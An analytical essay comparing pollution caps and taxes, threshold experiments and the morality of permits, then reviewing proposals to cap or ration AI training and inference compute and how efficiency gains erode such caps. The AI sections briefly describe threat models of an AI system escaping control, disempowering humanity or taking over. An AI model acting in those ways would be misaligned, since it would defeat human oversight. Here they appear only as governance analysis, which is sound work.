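In Weitzman's comparison, the tax has another advantage over separate fixed quotas when many firms' costs vary independently, because firms with cheaper options do more of the cutting. Tradable allowances give a cap the same advantage. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the slope rule to several governments that affect one another's pollution. If their uncertainties are independent, each government should still compare its own two slopes.

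For carbon dioxide, many economists conclude from this rule that a tax is better, at least over short periods. A year of global emissions adds only about 0.02 °C of warming, so the damage from one tonne hardly depends on how much else people emit that year. A tax would also have kept pressure on European firms to cut emissions when the price of allowances collapsed after 2008. The reserve that now withholds surplus allowances makes the European cap work a little more like a tax. The case for a cap is stronger over several decades, since total emissions over that time could approach a level where damage increases sharply.

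Fisheries are a less obvious case. According to Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), Weitzman found in 2002 that a tax on the catch works better than quotas when it is uncertain how many young fish will join the stock. Fish usually cost more to catch when they are scarce, so under a tax the boats stop earlier in a bad year and leave enough fish to breed. A quota allows the same catch however few fish there are. The tax works less well for species such as herring, which gather in dense shoals that are cheap to find and catch even when the stock is low.

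### Choosing a ceiling when nobody knows the danger point

So far the lake has had a known limit of 60 units. Suppose instead that scientists know only that the fish will die at some level between 40 and 80 units, with every level in that range equally likely. Each unit above 40 then adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of losing the fish. If the fish are worth €2,000, each of those units adds €50 to the expected loss. Cutting the 50th unit costs €50, so on these figures the best ceiling is 50 units, which leaves a 25% chance that the fish die.

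If the fish are worth €4,000, each unit above 40 adds an expected loss of €100. Even the 60th unit of cuts costs only €60, so the best ceiling is 40 units, which removes the risk altogether. The scientific evidence is the same in both cases, but the ceiling differs because people value the fish differently.

Uncertainty about the danger point can also weaken the case for a cap. When the danger point is known, the benefit of cuts changes abruptly there, and Weitzman's rule favours a cap. If the danger point could be anywhere in a wide range, every unit within that range adds the same expected loss, and the rule favours a tax. With fish worth €2,000, a tax of €50 a unit would therefore do better than a ceiling of 50 units. A cap is still better if a government wants to stay out of the danger range completely, as with the fish worth €4,000.

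Scientists often report the risk and leave the choice of limit to governments, as with carbon budgets. For fish stocks, ICES adds a safety margin to its critical level.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Countries need a reason to respect a cap. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of crossing a known catastrophic threshold can give them one, without courts or fines. If the catastrophe is bad enough and cheap enough to avoid, each country will do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

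Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They played once for real money in groups of ten, and the instructions did not mention climate. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. (Each student also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody ended up out of pocket.)

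If all ten players buy 15 chips, each spends €6, keeps €5 and receives €7.50 from the pool, ending with €12.50. If nobody buys any, each keeps €11 and loses €15, ending €4 down. Buying 15 chips is also in each player's own interest if the other nine have bought 135 between them, because spending €6 then prevents a €15 loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied what the players knew. In some groups, a computerised spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, between €10 and €20. In others it determined the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, and in a fourth set it determined both. The wheel spun only after everyone had bought their chips. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

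An uncertain threshold changes the incentives. If it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip within that range lowers the risk by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the pool, a total of €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip brings the group of ten €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player gains by leaving the expensive ones to the others.

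The same reasoning predicts where cooperation should break down. If the possible thresholds span a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds the price of €1 only if R is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with three narrower ranges. The table combines the two experiments, with ten groups in each row:

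| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Average chips per group | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 | 155.5 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 | 77.2 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 | 79.9 | 25% |

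Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that didn't make themselves safe still had a 30–80% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by five chips at each end, to 140–160, made every group fail. The best of these groups bought 139 chips, one too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

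The players were students who played a single round for small sums, and all had the same money and faced the same loss. Countries differ in wealth and exposure, and they negotiate for decades, which gives them time to build trust and punish cheating. The exact dividing line of 15.8 applies only to the payoffs in this game. But the difference between the two sides of that line is large. It arises because each player bears the full cost of a chip but gets only part of the benefit, and the same incentive exists outside the laboratory.

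An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups in such experiments cooperate more under an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Self-interested players would be expected to buy no chips, but Barrett and Dannenberg's players bought a large number. Many of them, however, bought only the cheap ones.

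### Can an arbitrary number work?

If nobody knows the real danger point, perhaps governments could simply agree on a number. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained why this might work. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People expected others to think of the station too, even though it was no better than many other places.

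Such an obvious choice is called a focal point. By this reasoning, a ceiling could guide behaviour without matching any natural threshold, if it is conspicuous and everyone expects everyone else to treat it as the limit. Schelling also applied the idea to war. Two armies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas, but they would find it much harder to settle on a permitted amount.

Barrett and Dannenberg's results support part of this. With a threshold of 150, the obvious share was 15 chips each, and 56% of players bought exactly that number. But an obvious number wasn't enough when the incentives were wrong. When the threshold was somewhere between 140 and 160, the safe total was 160, or 16 chips each. Players agreed on this number much more often than they acted on it: 69% proposed a total of 160 and 64% pledged 16 chips, but only 33% bought 16.

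Groups facing a range of 145–155 did better even though they had no obvious share to settle on. Splitting the safe total of 155 equally would have required 15.5 chips each, but players could buy only whole chips, so some had to buy more than others. Four groups still bought enough to be safe. Incentives therefore seem to have mattered more than a conspicuous number. This is consistent with Schelling's theory, in which a focal point helps people choose between outcomes that each would stick to if the others did, but doesn't give anyone a reason to stick to an outcome they would rather abandon.

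Governments have had a similar experience with the 2 °C target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) trace the target to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which presented the figure as "the scientific view". In their 2012 paper, they suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because a limit set by politicians would not have been credible. Exceeding a politically chosen number does not in itself cause damage. Governments agreed on 2 °C, but the cuts they pledged under the accord were too small to meet it.

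An arbitrary ceiling is more likely to work if countries create their own penalty for exceeding it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. They also cite the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, which set technical standards for oil tankers. Each country gained more from adopting those standards as others did the same. The experiments didn't test penalties of this kind, or a ceiling set by an outside authority. Countries would also need to agree on how to divide the total. The mackerel countries have accepted the same total for 2027, but they have no way of dividing it comparable to the experiments' "15 chips each".

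### Does a cap license the harm below it?

A cap of 60 units also permits 60 units. The philosopher Michael Sandel objected in 1997 that letting polluters pay for permits removes the stigma from pollution and makes it "just another cost of doing business". *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) explains that Sandel distinguishes a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is only a price. He also argues that rich countries should not be able to meet their obligations by paying others, because global cooperation needs a sense of shared sacrifice.

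Kim replies that every rule short of a complete ban licenses some pollution. Under a law that allows each factory ten tonnes a year, a factory can emit those tonnes for free, whereas under a tax or an auctioned cap it has to pay for them. So the objection that a cap is a licence to pollute applies equally to ordinary pollution limits, and comparing a cap with a total ban is unfair.

The objection is much stronger for acts that are wrong in themselves. A government that issued 100 permits a year for assault would be doing something seriously wrong, even if assaults fell. Diffuse harms are different because a single contribution does little or no damage and may be a normal part of life. Sandel later accepted this about carbon dioxide, which people emit whenever they breathe out, and said that only excessive emissions deserve stigma.

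His claim about stigma is also partly a prediction, and Kim tested it on more than 2,300 Americans. They read that an invented pollutant called malzene was subject to a limit on each polluter, a tax, a cap with trading, or no rule. People who read about the tax or the cap did not consider malzene less immoral than people who read about the limit did. For the cap, the results rule out a drop in perceived immorality of more than about two points on a 100-point scale.

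When a company polluted within the rules, 65% of the cap group judged the pollution morally bad, compared with 58% of the tax group and 44% of the group with the ordinary limit. Overall, 82% of participants thought markets in pollution were morally wrong. People may dislike these markets without becoming more tolerant of pollution. But participants read only once about a fictional substance, and Kim acknowledges that living with such a market for years might change attitudes more.

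Putting a price on something can weaken people's other reasons for behaving well. Heutel and Kelleher cite a well-known study in which fining parents for collecting their children late from day care led to more late pick-ups. They also cite an experiment in which a small fine made people less selfish, and they note that ordinary regulation might weaken moral motives too. They treat this mainly as a question of whether a policy works. They think whether it is acceptable for rich countries to buy their way out of cuts depends on whether the target and the sharing of burdens are fair to begin with.

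A cap with trading can also make voluntary restraint pointless. If a family uses less electricity or a country closes a coal plant, other firms can use the freed allowances unless the government withdraws them. Under a tax, the family's saving would lower total emissions.

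## Proposals to cap or ration AI compute

A sensible cap requires a quantity that can be measured, and compute easily qualifies because data centres already meter and bill for it. The other conditions are harder to meet, since harm would have to depend on total compute and rise with it, and one FLOP would have to do about as much harm as another. Whether these conditions hold depends on how the compute is used. Training compute affects how capable models become, while inference compute affects how much those models do in the world.

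### Which harms follow the total

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons and training compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the two grow in proportion, partly because companies also need compute to find better algorithms. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If that can happen, limiting compute would slow progress less than the paper calculates.

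Capability also depends on how developers concentrate their compute. One training run of 10^27 FLOP uses as much compute as a thousand runs of 10^24, but it would normally produce a far more capable model than any of them. If the danger is a single system that escapes control, the size of the largest run matters more than the total compute used.

Total compute matters more for the pace of progress, since researchers use a lot of compute on experiments. But the effect of a given amount still depends on who uses it and for what. Five companies that keep their results secret may repeat one another's experiments, and so advance the field less than one company with the same total compute. Compute used to test safeguards may even reduce the risk.

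Inference also uses enough compute to matter. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an average question and answer. At that rate, OpenAI's roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day would take about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, close to what it takes to train a leading model.

Electricity use rises with total inference, and emissions mostly do too, although a data centre that runs on coal emits far more per FLOP than one that runs on hydropower. A compute cap is much less suited to limiting the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the same 8 × 10^14 FLOP could produce a short poem or a decision on an asylum claim, and nobody knows how to weight one against the other.

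### Limits on a run, a share or a total

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a year and uses 60 of them for research that makes its models more capable. A rule that no training run may exceed five units would still let it use all 60 by splitting them across twelve runs.

A rule that such research may use at most 15% of a company's compute would cut it to 15 units. But the limit would rise to 30 units if the company doubled its compute, and a new company of the same size could use another 15. An industry-wide cap would keep the total at 15 units in both cases, though the two companies would have to share it. A percentage avoids disputes over how to divide the total because every company follows the same rule.

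### Tradable permits for large training runs

Christoph (2026) makes the proposal closest to a carbon market in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", based on their compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for these runs, which the regulator would auction and developers could trade. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

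Christoph's main aim is to give developers a financial reason to invest in safety. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. With 100 permits, each normally worth one unit of compute, developers could use 200 units in total if they all had a multiplier of 0.5, but only 50 if they all had a multiplier of 2. The scheme would therefore fix total risk-weighted compute, while total physical compute could rise or fall.

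The Montreal Protocol also weights its units, but scientists can measure how much ozone a chemical destroys, and nobody can measure a developer's risk that way. Christoph prefers to regulate compute because judging what a model can do is subjective, but setting his multiplier requires much of the same judgement.

Trading could also make the largest model more dangerous. If five developers hold 20 permits each and one buys the other 80, total compute stays the same, but the buyer can train a model with five times as much compute as before. This concentration of compute is another kind of hot spot. The regulator could prevent it by also limiting the size of each training run, which Christoph does not propose.

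He accepts that "compute is not harm", that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research. He replies that bank regulators manage similar problems and that imperfect pricing is better than none. This reply is reasonable if compute roughly tracks harm. That may be true for harm from the pace of AI development, but the reply is less convincing for misuse, since a small model adapted for cyberattacks could do more damage than a large one that forecasts the weather.

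### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference and leave training alone, because they fear that a limit on training would damage research. They want to reduce emissions and help small companies and universities compete with the largest developers. Each company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's power allowance. O is its output, measured as the FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per FLOP, and C is an adjustment, normally 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that uses clean energy and lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. A company that needs less power than the benchmark would have allowances left over to sell.

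O is the company's own use, so a company that uses more compute receives more allowances, and the formula does not fix a total. If every company doubles its FLOP and the regulator tightens the benchmark by 10%, the total number of allowances rises by 80% (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). Bornstein and Bedi expect the falling benchmark to reduce the total FLOP used, but a company whose power use per FLOP falls as fast as the benchmark can run as many FLOP as before. The EU gives industry free allowances under a similar formula, but only within a total that lawmakers have already set.

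### Letting the permit price adjust

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that their system would reduce computation. In their model, a company chooses how many FLOP to use (x) and how many to sell as permits (y), so as to make this expression as large as possible:

u = −x^(−k) − ax + by, where x + y can be at most F

The term x^(−k) is the AI model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more compute, and k determines how fast. Each FLOP costs a, a permit for one FLOP costs b, and the company's allowances cover F FLOP. A negative y means the company buys permits.

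The company gains nothing by leaving permits unused, so y = F − x. Putting this into the expression gives −x^(−k) − (a + b)x + bF. The best x is the point where one more FLOP reduces the error by exactly as much as it costs, including the permit. That gives:

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Without the system, b is zero and the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), which is more. Any positive permit price therefore reduces computation.

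But the company's allowance, F, does not appear in the result. A company with twice the allowance would use the same amount of compute and sell more permits, because each FLOP it uses requires a permit it could have sold. The model gives this result because Bornstein and Bedi treat the permit price, b, as given. In effect, they describe a tax of b per FLOP combined with a payment of bF to the company. As with any tax, total compute use then depends on the number of companies and their costs.

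Four identical companies with k = 1 and a = 0.01 would each use (1/0.01)^(1/2) = 10 units without permits, or 40 in total. If permits cost 0.03, each would use (1/0.04)^(1/2) = 5 units, or 20 in total, whatever its allowance. At that price, all four would want to sell seven units if the regulator gave them 12 each, or buy three if it gave them two each, so there would be no buyers in the first case and no sellers in the second.

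To turn this into a cap, the regulator has to fix the total and let the price move until companies want to use exactly that amount. With n identical companies and a total of T, each uses T/n, and the price is:

b = k(n/T)^(k+1) − a

For four companies and a cap of 20 units, this gives (4/20)² − 0.01 = 0.03. The price changes with the cap and the number of companies:

| Companies | Cap (units) | Permit price | Use per company | Total use |
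|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.008 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.03 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 20 |

If four more companies join, the price rises from 0.03 to 0.15 and total use stays at 20 units. If the price stayed at 0.03, the eight companies would use 40 units, as much as the original four used without permits.

Bornstein and Bedi show that permits can leave a company better off if its allowance is large enough, but the gain comes from selling permits, which requires a buyer. In the example with four companies and a cap of 20, nobody trades, and each company's u falls from −0.20 to −0.25. The argument for the cap then has to rest on benefits to other people, which the model leaves out.

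The regulator would still need a way to divide the fixed total. It could use each company's share of all computation, adjusted by C. But a company that used more compute this year would then get a larger share next year, which would refund part of what it paid for permits and so encourage it to use more. Basing shares on a fixed past period would remove that incentive but favour established companies, and Bornstein and Bedi want to help new ones.

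A simpler objection to their environmental aim is that a cap on emissions from power stations would address the harm directly. They criticize a proposed electricity tax on data centres because it would penalize those that use clean energy. But their own benchmark also counts power regardless of source, and only the adjustment factor C can correct for that.

### A ban on large runs, with control of the chips

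*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit any single training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in Miotti's treaty. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be free of controls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted the agreement, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

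The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these limits. Its members would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. People could keep using today's models, but inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

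Scher and colleagues consider leakage decisive. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft does not limit the total number of runs or the amount of inference. The coalition could use its control of the chips to impose such limits later, but for now that control is meant for checking individual runs. This suits the harm that concerns Scher and colleagues, a single system powerful enough to disempower humanity. The draft would do little about the slow spread of existing AI through banks and ministries, because it deliberately preserves access to that AI.

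The main technical weakness is that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues respond by setting a low limit of 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at that limit more capable over time, which is one reason they would restrict research too.

Those research restrictions are probably the hardest part to defend, because governments would be policing ideas as well as machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would carry some risk of authoritarian abuse, sacrifice useful AI and give up the American lead. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The argument is much weaker for readers who think the chance is far lower.

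### A ceiling on chips and robots

The clearest aggregate cap appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They reach the deal in 2029, and AI companies then have to publish their research. AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, presents this policy, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

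Under Plan A, countries also limit production of chips and robots to fourfold growth a year, according to a passage quoted in the review *plan a by ai 2040*. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit that counts AI chips in terms of Nvidia's H100. Companies trade permits, which cost around $200,000 per robot, so 80 million would be worth about $16 trillion. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, explain that countries use compute permit trading to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, and that the proceeds fund a dividend for citizens.

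Chips remain usable for years, so a deal that slows research while factories keep producing chips increases the danger if the deal later collapses. Kokotajlo says in the interview that companies could then resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute, and AI would advance even faster than it would have without the deal. He therefore wants countries to destroy data centres built after the deal if it breaks down.

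The cap alone would not prevent this build-up. If compute quadruples every year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in a little over three years, while the deal is meant to last about a decade. Returning the world to its earlier state would therefore depend mostly on destroying the new data centres.

The reviewer expects dividing the total among countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious point on which they could settle. The reviewer also expects permits to cost more than $200,000 and the limit on robots to slow economic growth considerably. Countries already fight over shares of the mackerel catch, and they would have even more reason to fight over these shares because trillions of dollars would be at stake.

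Another objection is that more efficient algorithms could make limits on giant data centres ineffective. In a discussion of the scenario with members of the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. One reply was that Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms, though without banning researchers from sharing ideas. Another participant suggested a variant that would let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips much more severely, and guessed that this could gain 15–30 years. That variant would depend much more on the cap than Plan A does.

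The cap would also have to cover ordinary computers if enough of them could replace AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests that countries might need to require permits for consumer hardware, or redesigned chips that can't train AI, if production seemed likely to roughly double.

In the interview, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries carry out the plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the hopes for political cooperation behind the plan to a fairy tale.

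### Limits on how companies divide their compute

Members of the same group have also proposed simpler rules for the United States. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present four options, which they wrote in about a week and describe as tentative. They published it in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for ways to control the pace of AI development.

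The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The next option would require at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including secret research to improve models. The government would adjust the percentages as it measured how fast models were improving.

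Auditors would not have to decide whether a project counted as safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so their rivals would also get any advance in capabilities. Lifland and colleagues expect this requirement to discourage cheating and make obvious violations easy to notice. It would not stop a company from publishing work that made everyone's models more capable.

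An alternative to these percentages is to let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. That limit would still allow each company a risk of about 11% over a year, and it would depend on estimates much more subjective than a share of compute.

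In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a maximum for capabilities research instead. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the figures. In this example from the proposal, a company moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
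| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company also trains on some of its customers' conversations. Counting the compute used for those conversations brings the capabilities total to 66% before the change and 20% after it.

In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a stricter cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use the year to put more lasting rules in place.

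Such an estimate depends on how fast a company's total compute grows, as a simple separate calculation shows. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of the company's compute leaves that research with 23% of its previous compute. If total compute quadruples every year, research compute returns to its old level in about 13 months, or about 26 months if total compute only doubles every year. In either case, the research stays behind by that many months however long the cap lasts, because total compute keeps growing. The calculation assumes that progress depends only on research compute, that companies comply and that no developer outside the rules catches up.

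Dean and Larsen's cap also requires a judgement that the August proposal avoided, about which work counts towards the cap. They count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that the line is hard to define. A company could label its research as safety work or run it on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen claim that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

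Advocates of reallocation worry mainly that AI will become too capable too quickly, but moving compute to customers could make AI more pervasive and so increase diffuse harm. In the example above, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company could run about 2.7 times as much AI for them. That could speed up the replacement of human work and judgement that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Some supporters of reallocation regard wider use of AI as a benefit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose moving resources away from the riskiest research once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, partly so that people can benefit from existing AI sooner. They are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, and they warn against broad bans on data centres.

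### An index that tightens safeguards

A government could also measure the total without capping it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the international banking rules known as Basel III, which require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. He wants to detect risks that build up across several AI companies at once, and he starts with the systems they use internally. For each model m, he calculates "effective compute-at-risk":

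ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is effective training compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. Both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the autonomy of the industry's most autonomous model for A and the reach of its most widely used model for R. A model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10^25.

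A model with a high score would need more testing, independent audits or tighter limits on what it can access. A powerful model with no outside connections would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models. A coordinator would also add up the scores of the most important companies and watch how fast the sum rises, without capping it. If the sum rose quickly, or if models crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the coordinator could tighten safeguards for all of them, then relax the safeguards when progress slowed.

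ECAR comes closer to measuring diffuse harm than compute alone does, because it accounts for what models can do and whom they affect. But it scores autonomy and reach on relative scales, which could hide a general increase in either. Suppose ten models each have an effective compute of 10, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.5, for a total score of 25. If every model in the industry, including the leading one, became twice as autonomous, each would still score 0.5 for autonomy and the total would stay at 25. Mehta regards a scale that moves with the industry as an advantage, but it would be a serious flaw in a cap, because the total could stay within the limit while AI as a whole became more autonomous. Slow, steady growth might also never trigger the tighter safeguards, even if it eventually did as much harm as a surge.

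Mehta discusses the objection that his measures are estimates built on estimates and could give false assurance. Errors also multiply, so if evaluators underestimate both autonomy and reach by half, the score is a quarter of what it should be. He replies that the measures are a starting point for trials, which could show that they don't work. He would also require standard scoring tables and outside audits, because companies would have an incentive to lower their scores without lowering the risk. These precautions are sensible, but until somebody runs the trials, the index is better suited to prompting questions than to setting a legal limit.

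### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Main harm it targets | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Total risk-weighted compute for large training runs | Unsafe development and misuse | One developer could buy most of the permits and train a much larger model |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for inference, with no fixed total unless the regulator adds one | Emissions and concentration of the industry | Allowances grow with each company's own use |
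| Scher and colleagues | Compute in a single training run | Loss of control to superintelligence | Nobody knows the dangerous level, and the research restrictions are intrusive |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Total chips and robots, with yearly growth | A race to superintelligence | Countries have no agreed way to divide the total, and compute still builds up |
| Lifland and colleagues | Minimum shares of a company's compute for customers and published safety work | Rapid growth in capabilities | The remaining share grows with the company's total compute |
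| Dean and Larsen | Maximum share of a company's compute for capabilities research | Rapid growth in capabilities | The boundary of capabilities research is unclear, and more compute goes to spreading AI |
| Mehta | No ceiling; a rising index tightens safeguards | Risks that build up across companies | Relative scales can hide growth across the whole industry |

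## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a cap fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year. Effective compute, which Mehta uses in his index, accounts for this:

effective compute = A × C

C is the number of FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency compared with a chosen starting year. If researchers halve the compute that a given capability requires, A doubles, and 10^24 FLOP achieves what 2 × 10^24 did before.

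If A grows by a factor of g each year, a cap must shrink by the same factor each year to hold effective compute constant. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g between 3 and 60. The table applies four values from that range to a limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run, the figure in the drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Efficiency doubles every | Yearly cut needed | Limit after three years (FLOP) |
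|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 67% | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 83% | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 94% | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 98% | 4.6 × 10^18 |

Effort creep in fishing, at 2% a year, takes about 35 years to double what a fleet can catch. Even at the slowest rate in the table, effective compute doubles about 55 times as fast. At that rate, a regulator who ignores the problem for two years allows nine times the effective compute, compared with 4% more fishing for a fisheries regulator.

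A cap on inference has the same weakness. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites an estimate that open models become about three times as efficient to run each year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, banks could process three times as many loan applications each year as the year before under an unchanged inference cap.

### How researchers estimate the rate

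An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year.

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that estimate was based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, over which time the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). It covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

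In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with this formula:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the model's training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparisons within three families of Meta models, where models share methods and differ mainly in compute, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

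The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family implies a gain of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family implies 20×. Across all three model families, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does not use the formula. For each of several scores on a combined test index, it finds the models that reached the score with the least training compute so far, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median gain was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which casts doubt on the method.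 Overall, MIRI expected a gain of 20× in the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But when the author asked for a forecast, the commenter predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall about thirteenfold in a year. Both the commenter and the author therefore expected much more than 3× a year.

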